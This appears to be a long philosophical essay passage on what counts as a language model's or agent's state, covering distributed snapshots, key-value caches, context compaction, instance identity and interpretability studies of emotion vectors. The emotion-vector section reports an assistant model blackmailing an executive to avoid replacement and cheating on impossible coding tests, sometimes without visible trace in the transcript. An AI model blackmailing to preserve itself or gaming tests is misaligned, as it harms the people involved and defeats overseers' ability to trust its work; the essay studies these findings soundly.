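Physicists have long argued about whether the state of a gas, given by quantities such as pressure and temperature, is a property of the gas or a measure of our ignorance about its molecules. Shalizi and Moore point out that if the state were only a measure of ignorance, an ice cube would melt because somebody had lost track of its molecules. But if it were purely a physical fact, there should be one correct level of description, and physicists successfully describe the same fluid by its overall temperature, by the density at each point, or by its molecules.

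They argue that the current state is partly a fact and partly a choice. An observer chooses her starting measurements based on what she can measure and cares about. Often these measurements are not enough to predict their own future, because what happens next also depends on what happened earlier. She then has to add variables until the description has the Markov property, meaning that knowing more about the past would not improve its predictions. The physics determines when she can stop, and for a given set of starting measurements, there is exactly one coarsest description that includes them and has this property.

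Shalizi and Moore give the example of a magnet. How a piece of iron responds to a magnetic field depends on the fields it has been in before. A physicist can predict the response from the whole record of past fields or from a measurement of how magnetised the iron is now. The two methods are equivalent. The iron's present condition is enough to predict its response, even though the iron contains no list of past fields.

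A coarse description can even be more efficient than a detailed one, in the sense that a larger share of its information helps predict the future. Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon whose energy fluctuates slightly. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87%) help predict its future in millisecond steps. Specifying every molecule takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of these help with prediction, even though the steps are now a nanosecond long.

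"The assistant is protecting the old table" is also a coarse description, and the same test applies. It picks out a state if someone who knows only this and the next message can predict what the assistant will do, including whether it will still be protecting the table afterwards, as accurately as someone who has read the whole history. If the prediction fails whenever the notes file is missing, the observer should add the presence of the notes to the description. An observer who cares only about the table may need very few variables, while one who also cares about the assistant's tone of voice will need more. They can both be right because they are asking about different things.

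### Does constant change rule out states?

One argument for calling states fictions is that the system never stops changing, so any description of its current state is out of date by the time someone gives it.

But constant change is what much of physics describes, and the standard way to describe it assigns a state to every instant. If someone throws a ball straight up, and *x* is its height and *v* its velocity, then

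d*x*/d*t* = *v*, d*v*/d*t* = −*g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A ball thrown at 10 metres per second is 3.8 metres up after half a second and still rising at 5.1 metres per second. It never stays in one state for any length of time, but at each instant its height and velocity are definite, and together they determine the rest of its flight. James's stream of consciousness, which flows without joints, could have a state at each instant in the same way.

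The example does show how a description can leave out part of the state. The ball passes a height of 3.8 metres twice, and a still photograph would look the same both times, although the ball is about to keep rising the first time and keep falling the second. Someone who described the ball by height alone might decide that its behaviour had no fixed relation to its state, when the description was missing the velocity.

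Something can also last while a system constantly changes. If we ignore air resistance, the ball's total energy stays the same throughout the flight, even though its height and velocity keep changing. The code for a remembered orientation in Wolff and colleagues' working-memory experiment was stable in the same way.

Delays make a system's state harder to identify. With a long pipe between tap and shower head, the water coming out now depends on where the tap was ten seconds ago, so the state has to include the temperature of the water all along the pipe, not just the tap's present position. Similarly, in a system with many parts that send each other messages, much of the state may be in messages that have not yet arrived.

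### Many parts and no common clock

Minsky's essay *Momentary Mental Time* challenges the idea of a mind's state "now". In his example, you meet your friend Jack. One part of your mind recognises his face and another his voice, and both send messages to other parts. A part called Places, which deals with locations, gets the face recogniser's message first, while a part called Quotes, which remembers things Jack has said, gets the voice recogniser's message first. So the order of seeing Jack and hearing him is different for the two parts.

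Messages between parts of the mind take time, so no part can get certain information about what another is doing at the same moment. It can only send a query, and the answer may be out of date when it arrives. Minsky concludes that each part of the mind exists in "a slightly different world of time".

His argument concerns the information available to the parts. A neuroscientist with an accurate clock and good enough instruments could still tell whether the face or the voice was recognised first. But the argument undermines the idea that a mind can observe its own total state, and it applies to any computer system spread over several machines.

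In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), Chandy and Lamport worked out what such a system can determine about its own state. The system's processes, which are running programs, share no clock or memory. They communicate through channels that deliver messages in the order sent, after an unpredictable delay. Chandy and Lamport compare recording the system's state to photographing a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for one picture. Several photographers must take pictures at slightly different times, without making the birds hold still, and the pictures must still fit together into a meaningful whole.

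In their example, two processes pass a single token back and forth, but the difficulty is easier to see with money. Account A holds 100 units and account B holds 50. A sends 40 to B. If an auditor notes A's balance before the payment leaves and B's after it arrives, she gets 100 and 90, a total of 190, because she has counted the 40 twice. If she notes A's balance after the payment leaves and B's before it arrives, she gets 60 and 50, a total of 110, because she has missed the 40. To get the correct total, she has to count the money in transit exactly once.

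Chandy and Lamport solve this with a special message called a marker, which the system can use without pausing its ordinary work. Any process can start by recording its own state and then sending a marker down each outgoing channel before sending anything else. When a marker reaches a process that has not yet recorded its state, that process does so at once, records the channel the marker came through as empty, and sends out markers in the same way. If the process has already recorded its state, it records as "in transit" every message that arrived on that channel between that recording and the marker's arrival.

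Suppose B starts the procedure. It records its balance of 50, sends a marker to A, and then pays 10 to A. Meanwhile A, which has not yet received anything from B, pays 40 to B. The marker reaches A, which records its balance of 60, notes that nothing was in transit from B, and sends a marker back behind the 40. Then the 10 arrives at A. The 40 arrives at B ahead of A's marker, so B records it as having been in transit.

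| Moment | A | B | In transit to B | In transit to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B records its balance | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B pays 10 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| A pays 40, then records its balance | 60 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| The 10 arrives | 70 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| The 40 arrives | 70 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| **Recorded overall state** | **60** | **50** | **40** | **0** |

Every row adds up to 150, including the recorded one, but the recorded state matches none of the others. A never held 60 while B held 50, because B had already paid out its 10 by the time A paid its 40.

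Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could nevertheless have passed through the recorded state on its way from the state it was in when the recording began to the state it was in when the recording ended. The proof works by reordering events. B paid 10 before A paid 40, but neither payment influenced the other. If A had paid first, each account would have had the same sequence of events, and the system would have passed through exactly the recorded state and ended up with the same balances.

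The record can therefore support true conclusions about properties that, once true, stay true. Chandy and Lamport call these stable properties. Their examples include a computation having finished and a system being deadlocked, with every process waiting for another. If the recorded state has a stable property, the system has it by the end of the recording. If not, the system lacked it when the recording began but may have acquired it since. The record gives no such guarantee for properties that come and go. For example, an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that A once held 60 while B held 50.

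Many agents are systems of this kind. Suppose the database assistant now consists of a planner, a copier that moves the records and a checker that inspects the results, each running separately and sending messages to the others. The planner hands a batch of records to the copier. If an engineer reads the planner's list before the handover and the copier's list after it, she will find the batch in both places. If she reads the copier's list before the handover and the planner's after it, she may find the batch in neither. She might report that the agent is confused about its work, when the inconsistency comes from reading the lists at different times. Markers would fix this, provided they cover every route by which the parts affect each other. Chandy and Lamport assume that processes share no memory, so if the planner and the copier both edit the same notes file, the engineer has to treat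 the file as a separate process.

A consistent record would let her establish that all the parts have finished and no messages are outstanding, which is a stable property as long as nobody sends new work. Intentions are harder to establish. The planner may draft a plan to delete the old table and abandon the plan a minute later, and the copier may get permission to delete tables only after that. A record could contain both the plan and the permission even though the agent never had them at the same time. This would be misleading evidence of what the agent was about to do. But by Chandy and Lamport's theorem, the agent could have had both at once if messages had travelled at different speeds, which a safety team would want to know.

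This is a better argument for the no-fact claim than the one from constant change, because it shows that "the state of the whole agent now" may have several candidates, with nothing inside the agent to determine which is correct. It still doesn't establish the claim, because each account had a definite balance at every point in its own sequence of events, and Chandy and Lamport's model starts from a sequence of real overall states, which an outside clock could in principle have tracked. The choice of description is also limited, since a record can show the 40 units in A, in the channel or in B, but is wrong if it shows them in two of these places.

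### Do agents help to make their own states?

All of this treats the state as something to discover. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup of Google DeepMind object to this view in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The standard theory assumes that the world is already divided into Markov states, which the agent moves through. In newer versions that use neural networks, the agent has to learn a Markov state internally. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that both approaches separate agent and environment too sharply, and that an agent "constantly co-creates with the environment".

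Harutyunyan and colleagues build on work by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, who studied how people arrange their surroundings to make tasks easier. Someone starting a job might lay out her tools in the order she will need them. In the computer game Tetris, even expert players quickly turn a falling piece on the screen to see where it fits, although they could turn it in their heads. These actions change what a person can learn from her surroundings, but do not directly advance the task. With her tools laid out, for example, she can glance at the workbench to know what comes next. Harutyunyan and colleagues say that such actions construct a state, and they treat writing in a notebook the same way.

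Harutyunyan and colleagues go on to argue that the pursuit of reward does not explain these actions well. Tidying a workbench brings no immediate reward, and the benefit may come much later. The standard learning equations assume Markov states, so when the current observation is not a Markov state, they treat the effects of the missing information as noise. An agent might learn by luck that tidying leads to reward, but not reliably. They conclude that agents also need a drive, which they call coherence, towards a good fit with their surroundings.

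Harutyunyan and colleagues propose representing features and weights as complex numbers, which have a size and an angle. Features describe how the environment appears to the agent, and weights describe what the agent values. When the angles of a feature and a weight match, their product is a real number. When the angles differ, the product has an imaginary part, which they interpret as the agent's confusion. They hypothesize that the Markov property is a special case of this matching, but leave the technical development to later work. They report no experiments and give no learning algorithm, so for now their case rests on the philosophical argument.

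Harutyunyan and colleagues raise an obvious reply themselves. The full history of an agent's observations and actions always has the Markov property, because it leaves out nothing from the past that could improve the prediction. That history includes tidying the workbench and writing in the notebook, so a state always exists, however much the agent has shaped its surroundings.

Harutyunyan and colleagues reply that this keeps the agent and environment detached, because it assumes there is a perfect, agent-independent description of the world that the agent can only try to approximate. They deny that any reality independent of the agent is relevant to its experience.

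The reply refutes the no-fact claim but establishes very little else. A complete history gets longer with every step, so an agent described by its history is never in the same state twice and could not learn from having been in a situation before. A finite agent also could not store its whole history for long. A useful state has to group histories together, and here Harutyunyan and colleagues have a point, because the compact summaries available to an agent depend partly on what the agent does.

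If the agent in the server example remembers nothing and sees only the latest reading, its observation is not a state, because "up" means something different after five readings of "up" than after five of "down". But the agent could keep a tally on a whiteboard that it can see, adding one for "up" and subtracting one for "down". It could then learn everything relevant about the past by looking at the whiteboard. The agent would have made its present observation into a state by acting on its surroundings, and a purely internal account of its memory would leave this out.

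But the whiteboard has a definite number on it, and that number has definite effects on what the agent will do next. A state that an agent helped to produce is still a fact, just as a house is still real though someone built it. The examples also don't establish the stronger claim that nothing independent of the agent is relevant to its state. If the sensor is faulty, the agent's tally will be wrong about the server however the agent interprets it.

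Harutyunyan and colleagues also note some freedom in where to draw the line between an agent and its environment. If the whiteboard counts as part of the environment, the agent has no memory and merely reads its surroundings, but if it counts as part of the agent, the agent has an internal state that lasts from one reading to the next. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, because the combined state of the agent and its surroundings determines what happens next, and moving the line only reassigns the whiteboard from one to the other. Whether the agent has a persistent *internal* state can therefore depend on where the line is drawn, though a number lasts from one reading to the next either way.

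## What does a language model carry from one step to the next?

In every language model, the text plays the role of the whiteboard in the server example, growing by one token at each step. The server usually also keeps intermediate results, which are the best candidate for an inner state that lasts from one token to the next.

### One token's path through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) illustrate this in *Where is the Mind?* with the words "Michael Jordan plays". For simplicity, each word here counts as one token.

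When the model reaches "plays", it turns the token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer updates this vector in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron, processes the vector without adding information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

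For attention, the model computes three shorter lists of numbers from each token's vector. The key indicates what kind of information the token offers, the value contains the information itself, and the query represents what the token needs from the others. The model compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token so far, including its own, and gives token *i* the share

exp(*q*·*kᵢ* / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*kⱼ* / √*d*)

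where *d* is the number of entries in a key. The shares add up to one. The model mixes the tokens' values in these proportions and adds the result to the current token's vector. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

When the model processed "Jordan", one attention head brought in information from "Michael". The multilayer perceptrons combined the two names and added the fact, stored in the weights, that this person plays basketball. When the model processes "plays", another head brings that fact over from "Jordan", which makes "basketball" a likely next token. The software picks a token, and the process repeats with that token as the input to the first layer.

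After each step, the software keeps the text, which is now one token longer, along with the weights and the keys and values of every token processed so far. It discards the other vectors it computed, including the queries, and the probabilities of the tokens it did not choose. If "baseball" had a 4% chance and was not chosen, the text does not record this, though the model could compute the figure again.

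*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that no computation goes on between one token and the next. If a busy data centre pauses halfway through a reply, the model is dormant until the reply resumes. During the pause, the keys and values stay in the server's memory but are inactive, like James's brain paths.

### What the key-value cache holds

The stored keys and values make up the key-value cache, whose size is easy to work out:

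bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

For each token, the model's cache stores a key and a value in every key-value head of every layer. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer, and 128 numbers in each key or value. At 2 bytes a number, the keys and values take up 327,680 bytes per token, or about 33 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. At four characters a token, the text takes up about 400 kilobytes, so the cache is about 80,000 times larger.

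Beckmann and Butlin use the same dimensions to argue, in reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, that successive steps are richly connected. When this model predicts what follows token 101, it can draw on 64,000 key-value pairs stored from the previous 100 tokens. By their account, Birch holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, and he considers that connection too weak for any lasting mind.

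The size of the cache is a poor measure of the connection between steps. When the weights are fixed, the text determines everything in the cache, apart from rounding, so the cache adds no information about the past. It does add a causal link, because the model can use a result it stored earlier instead of working out again at every token who Michael Jordan is.

A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that such stored results do affect behaviour. They gave Qwen 3 32B, another open model, a conversation in which the assistant gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they altered the stored keys and values by about 15% along a direction associated with the ordinary assistant character, in 16 layers and only at tokens the assistant had produced. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the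 edit and a language model every time with it. On 12 further questions, the edit lowered the average score for the conscious-sounding character from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

They also measured activity along this direction while the model was processing the user's messages. This activity was nearly the same whether or not they had held the assistant's replies close to the ordinary character. So the character seems to lapse while the model reads and to return when it writes, partly through attention to the cache. This looks a lot like the Off periods in the monkeys. But both results come from one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary. The editing test shows that the cache can shift the character, but not that the character depends only on the cache, since the words of the conversation also indicate the character.

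The cache does well as a memory trace by the standards applied to the monkeys' synapses, because it is specific to one episode and altering it changes what the model retrieves.

### Deleting the cache and rebuilding it

A server can delete the whole cache and recompute it from the text. This works because each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the keys and values of the fiftieth token depend only on the first fifty tokens and the weights. Engineers call this recomputation "prefilling". It is faster than the original generation because the server already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel.

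In exact arithmetic, the rebuilt cache would be identical to the old one, but computers round, and the rounded result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

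Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order of addition varies in practice. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up long sums differently depending on the batch size. So a reply can depend very slightly on how busy the server is. Caching can also change the order. For example, if the software adds in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached tokens separately from new ones, it needs five blocks for 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, but only four if it processes all 128 together.

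The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software always choosing the most probable token. It got 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab made the order of addition independent of the batch, all 1,000 replies matched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and builds on the lab's solution.

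Rounding errors matter mainly when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, while in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The answers diverged at some point on over 90% of the problems with numbers in a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. The experiment did not delete any caches, but the differences have the same cause, rounding error.

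*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compares cached with recomputed generation. It reports that the two texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of 16-bit runs, and that the differences vanished in a separate 32-bit test. But its figures are hard to reconcile. The gap between the two runs' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, averages between 10.7 and 12.8 in the main experiment but only about 0.11 to 0.12 for the 16-bit runs in the 32-bit comparison. The larger values are far too big for rounding alone and may partly reflect texts that had already diverged. The models also solved fewer than 7% of the problems. The study supports the view that recomputing can change a later token, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

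Despite these rounding differences, a rebuilt cache is the same kind of state as the original. The same differences can occur in a conversation that never leaves its server, whenever the batch size changes. Rebuilding can't change anything the model has already written, because the server reads those tokens from the text.

### Models that overwrite their state

Recurrent models work differently. Instead of keeping separate entries for each token, they keep one block of numbers of fixed size and replace it at every step. If *h* is the block and *x* the new input, then

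*hₜ* = *f*(*hₜ₋₁*, *xₜ*)

In the simplest state-space models, a related family, the update is a weighted sum:

*hₜ* = *A* *hₜ₋₁* + *B* *xₜ*

*A* determines how much of the old state remains, and *B* determines how the new input enters the state. In some newer versions, *A* and *B* depend on the input, so the model can keep some information longer than other information.

If a model's state is a single number that starts at zero, with *A* = 0.9 and *B* = 1, the inputs 1, 0, 0 produce the states 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The inputs 0, 0, 0.81 also end at 0.81. From then on the model will treat the two histories alike, whereas a transformer would still have three separate entries for each. The toilet-paper program that stored a running average had the same limitation, and the one that stored 20 separate prices was more like a transformer.

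A fixed-size state takes no more memory after 100,000 tokens than after 100, but the model can't get back what it has overwritten. A transformer leaves old entries untouched, even if later tokens pay them almost no attention. (The contrast is not absolute, because some models combine the two designs and some transformers limit certain layers to a window of recent tokens.)

A recurrent model is closer than a transformer to a continuously changing system, since every number in its state may change at every step. Yet its state is as definite as a transformer's cache, and an engineer can delete it and rebuild it by running the same text through the model again. So architecture affects how much of the past a model can use, but it doesn't determine whether the state persists or the server rebuilds it.

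### In what sense is the model stateless?

The rule "add one" has no memory. It turns 5 into 6 whatever numbers it received before. But if someone feeds each result back in, it produces 1, 2, 3, 4, and the rule and the feedback loop together form a counter, which has a state.

*The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a conversation with a language model as a loop in which each exchange adds to the history that the software sends with the next call. Two users who both write "yes, do it" will get different replies because their histories differ.

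"Stateless" is therefore accurate only for the bare model between calls. It is misleading for a conversation, where what happens next depends on what came before, and for a single reply, during which the cache grows with every token. Waites notes that some providers also let developers mark a point in the text up to which the server keeps its computed results between calls, and that reusing them costs about a tenth as much as computing them again.

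### What happens when the software changes the text

A model's rebuilt state matches the old one only if the text and the weights are the same as before. Much of what software does to a long conversation breaks that condition.

| Event | Text | Keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces a token | Grows by one token | Old entries stay, and the new token adds its own |
| The server deletes and rebuilds the cache | Stays the same | Come back, apart from rounding |
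| The software drops earlier reasoning | Loses a passage | Change for every token after the cut |
| The software summarises the history | Becomes much shorter | Change from the summary onward |
| The provider switches to another model | Stays the same | The new model computes its own |

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the software often removes this reasoning before the next turn. The answer's words stay, but their keys and values change, because the model first computed them while it could attend to the reasoning and now has to recompute them without it.

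Suppose a user asks the model to think of a number between 1 and 100 and keep it secret. The model writes "37" in its reasoning, then tells the user it has chosen. If the software drops the reasoning, 37 is gone from both the text and the rebuilt cache. When the user asks whether the number is above 50, the model will still answer, but 37 won't influence the answer, and another run might give the opposite one. This differs from the question of Sherlock Holmes's mole because there was a fact about the number until the software removed it.

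Summarising removes far more. Waites describes a supervisory program that pauses the agent when the context passes a set number of tokens, has another language model summarise the history, replaces the history with the summary, and lets the agent continue. In a test with the threshold set to zero, the summariser reduced 3,404 tokens to 541. Waites then asked the agent whether this process, called compaction, had happened to it, and the agent said no. It could describe the summary in its context accurately, but explained it as a briefing that the system had provided at the start. After Waites added the number of compactions to the context, the agent answered correctly.

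We would expect the wrong answer from a system that depends on its present text. A summary shows what the earlier conversation contained, but not that it replaced a longer version, unless that fact is included.

A summary can leave out important information. In an example from Waites, a user mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. A summary might mention the sport but omit the gambling problem, so that a later request for betting tips looks harmless. In the terms of the previous section, summarising merges histories, and it may merge two that call for different behaviour. Waites's remedy is to "pin" important passages so that the software copies them word for word into each new context.

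### A conversation that moves between servers

Beckmann and Butlin ask which thing, if any, would have the mind if a language model had one. One candidate is what they and others call a virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Successive messages may go to hardware in different places. In an example they take from the philosopher David Chalmers, the first message goes to New York, the second to Texas and the third to California.

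Sending the cache along would be the natural solution, but Beckmann and Butlin report that providers usually avoid it because of the cost of storing and transferring so much data. The new server receives the text and rebuilds the cache. Beckmann and Butlin see two ways to describe this:

- On the series reading, each server hosts a new instance, which begins by reconstructing the computational history of the one before it.
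- On the single-instance reading, there is one instance throughout, and the servers periodically reconstruct its internal states.

They find the single-instance reading plausible, since the weights are the same and the rebuilt cache is extremely similar to the old one. They think rounding differences are probably too small to change content such as a planned rhyme. They add that the question would not arise if the provider transferred the cache directly.

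Both readings imply the same probabilities for the next token, so no test of the model's replies could separate them. But one can ask what supporters of each reading would have to accept in other cases.

Suppose the conversation stays in New York, but the server there runs short of memory, deletes the cache, and rebuilds it a minute later. If rebuilding the cache starts a new instance, then one can start on the same machine, and a busy server will host more instances than a quiet one for the same conversations. A program that kept no cache and recomputed everything for each token would start a new instance with every token while producing the same text. If changing machines starts a new instance instead, then transferring the cache should start one too, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a transfer removes the problem. The single-instance reading avoids these results.

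The single-instance reading has more trouble with copies. A provider could send the same transcript to Texas and California at once and let two conversations continue from it. They would soon differ, so they can't both be the one original instance. On the series reading, they are two new instances. A supporter of the single-instance reading has to say that an instance can split, or that it survives only if nobody makes a second copy. The same problem arises without rebuilding, because a provider could also copy the cache twice.

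Forged transcripts are a problem for both readings. On the single-instance reading, the instance persists because its earlier states produced the text from which its later states are rebuilt. But a developer can write the assistant's earlier messages by hand. If the forged text matched a real conversation token for token, the server would build the same cache from it, apart from rounding differences. Only one of the two caches would continue an earlier instance, and nobody could tell which by inspecting the numbers. The same problem arises when the series reading describes an instance as having predecessors.

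So whether an instance has continued depends on where its text came from, much as whether a painting is an original depends on who painted it. The instance's present state can be the same either way. The single-instance reading has a slight advantage because it doesn't make the number of instances depend on how a server manages its memory. But the choice of reading makes no difference when predicting what the model will do next.

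### Does each turn start a new instance?

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) suggest that one could think of the model as a new instance at every turn. They point out that any language model could take over another model's conversation history and continue as if it had been there from the start.

In their own experiment, they asked Gemini, Google's model, to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. If the sentence and the judgement had come in separate turns, one instance might have been reporting on another, so they asked for both in a single reply, which they treat as the work of one entity.

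Another model can take over a conversation, so the text is portable, but that doesn't show that a takeover is just like an ordinary continuation. When the same model continues, it gets back nearly the same internal states. Beckmann and Butlin argue that keys and values are meaningful only to the model that computed them, so a different model has to compute its own, perhaps with quite different content. They conclude that a conversation that switches models hosts one mind after another, but they say Chalmers would count the whole thread as a single individual.

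The end of a turn also makes little difference to how the model runs. Computation stops after every token, not just at the end of a reply. The cache may survive into the next turn if the user answers quickly, and a server short of memory may drop it in the middle of a reply. If a new instance begins whenever the model has to start again from the text, then the end of a turn doesn't reliably mark the end of an instance.

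Comșa and Shanahan treat a reply as one unit because developers train and run these models to produce complete pieces of text from the point of view of one conversational agent. That convention is sensible for a study of single replies, but the same reasoning seems to cover longer stretches, since the database assistant's job took many turns and a promise made in one turn was supposed to still hold in the next.

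The end of a turn is a real break when the software removes something at that point. The assistant that chose 37 has lost its number by the next message, whether we count it as a new instance or as the old one with part of its state missing.

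## Do experiments find states that last, or states called up when needed?

A language model could handle a state, such as a character's nervousness, in at least three ways during a conversation. It might work out at one token that the character is nervous and keep a representation of this active at every later token. It might store the result in the keys and values, where it has no effect until a later token uses it. Or it might work nothing out until somebody asks. The replies could look the same in all three cases, so researchers have to read the activations token by token, or ask the model about something the text leaves open.

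The most thorough study of this question looks at emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the patterns it uses to represent that someone is afraid, proud or desperate. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

### How to read an emotion from activations

The team, at Anthropic, started with 171 words for emotions. They had the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels each emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, so every emotion had 1,200 stories. They recorded the model's activations on these stories from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and computed a vector for each emotion:

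*v*(emotion) = average activation in its stories − average activation across all the emotions

If an activation had only two numbers, and happy stories averaged (5, 2) and stories across all emotions averaged (3, 2), the "happy" vector would be (2, 0). Subtracting the overall average removes what the stories have in common. The team also removed the patterns that vary most in emotionally neutral text. To score a new token, they measured how far its activations point along the vector, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

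Such a vector might only detect emotional words, so the team tried messages whose wording doesn't signal danger. In one, a cheerful user has just taken 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol and wants more. In another, the dose is 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening. The two messages differ by a single digit, but the "terrified" vector is more active in the later layers for the larger dose.

The vectors also affect what the model does. Researchers can "steer" a model by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant that is about to be replaced, and it learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding "calm" instead lowered it to zero. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass,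 cheating rose from about 5% with desperation suppressed to about 70% with it boosted. Some of those transcripts showed no sign of desperation in the text, so someone who reads only the transcript can miss these patterns.

### Emotions that come and go with the text

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage and the words about to follow. They wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express, such as a message from someone unworried by weeks of chest pain. They then compared how active the vectors were at the end of each message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token the model reads before it replies. The two sets of scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11 (1 is a perfect match). The "loving" vector was more active at the colon in all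 eight cases.

The model then wrote the first 20 tokens of each reply. The vectors' activity during the reply correlated more strongly with their activity at the colon (0.87) than with their activity at the end of the user's message (0.59), so the model seems to represent the tone of its reply just before it starts to write. Eight messages is a small sample, though, and the correlation doesn't show that anything carried over from the colon. At every token of the reply, the model can still attend to the message that made a caring tone appropriate, so it could be working out the same tone again each time.

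The best evidence of reactivation comes from 16 short texts, each of which describes two people with different emotions and then mentions both again. A text might say that one friend is calm and the other is not. When it later refers to the calm friend as "her", the early layers show little sign of emotion, because "her" is not an emotional word. In the later layers, the "calm" vector becomes active again, while the vector for the other person's emotion stays low. The model appears to recover the emotion when it reaches a word that refers to her, much as one of Minsky's K-lines would bring back part of an earlier state.

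Some activity does outlast the words that caused it. In another pair of messages, a user says that things with their partner have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, and then both messages describe the same anniversary party in the same words. Activity in the later layers differed slightly between the two versions throughout the description, and the difference became large at the colon. This might be a mood that persists at a low level, or the model might be looking up "hard" or "good" again at every token. Activations alone don't show whether a pattern persists or the model rebuilds it at each step. Neuroscientists had the same difficulty with steady firing in monkeys.

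The team also looked for a place in the model reserved for the assistant's own emotions, but did not find one. The model uses one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for those of the other party. Both sets stayed much the same when the team relabeled the human and the assistant as "Person 1" and "Person 2". According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the vectors follow a character's emotions while Claude writes a story about them, and may go back to representing Claude's own when the story ends. An active "afraid" vector halfway through a ghost story therefore doesn't show that the assistant is afraid.

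### The search for a lasting mood

These vectors came from stories in which characters openly expressed the emotion, so they might miss an emotion that a character has but does not show. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on dialogues that each began by describing a character's emotional state. Depending on the dialogue, the character then expressed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

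| What the character did with the emotion | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed it naturally | 71.3% |
| Hid it | 76.0% |
| Left it unexpressed, on a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Left it unexpressed, while writing a story | 76.0% |
| Left it unexpressed, while discussing other people | 82.6% |

All five scores are far above chance, but they may not be evidence of a lasting mood. When the team ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, even the passages that activated it most did so weakly and had little recognisable emotional content. The team suspects that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The low score on neutral topics fits that suspicion, since a hidden emotion can affect the wording of a story or a remark about a colleague in more ways than it can affect the wording of a neutral discussion.

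They conclude that if the model does represent a character's mood throughout a conversation, it probably does so in one of two ways their method would miss. One is a nonlinear code. For example, a mood might depend on two numbers, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) meaning calm and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) meaning angry. The calm cases and the angry cases both average (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives zero, and no weighted sum of the two numbers can separate calm from angry. But a model could tell the moods apart by multiplying the numbers, which gives 1 for calm and −1 for angry.

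The other possibility is that the mood is stored in the keys and values of earlier tokens, and attention can retrieve it when it is relevant. A probe that reads the current token's activations would usually miss it, as EEG often misses an activity-silent memory. The reactivation results favor this possibility, which would still be a kind of lasting state.

A lasting mood would also be hard to recognize. During a programming task that the model could not solve honestly, the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt and fell once a cheat had passed the tests. A model that reacted afresh to the whole text at every token would produce the same graph as one with growing desperation, because each failure added another report of failure to the text.

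### Thinking of a number between 1 and 10

A secret is a good test of a lasting state because the text doesn't contain it. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a fixed line in which the model claims to have thought of one, they asked a single question, such as "Is it 4?" They asked each of the ten possible questions 200 times, each time in a new conversation.

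If a model has picked a number and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" must add up to one. For example, if it picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the other 40%, it will say yes to "Is it 7?" 60% of the time, yes to "Is it 3?" 40% of the time, and no to everything else. In general,

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

because each conversation has exactly one secret number, whatever the question turns out to be.

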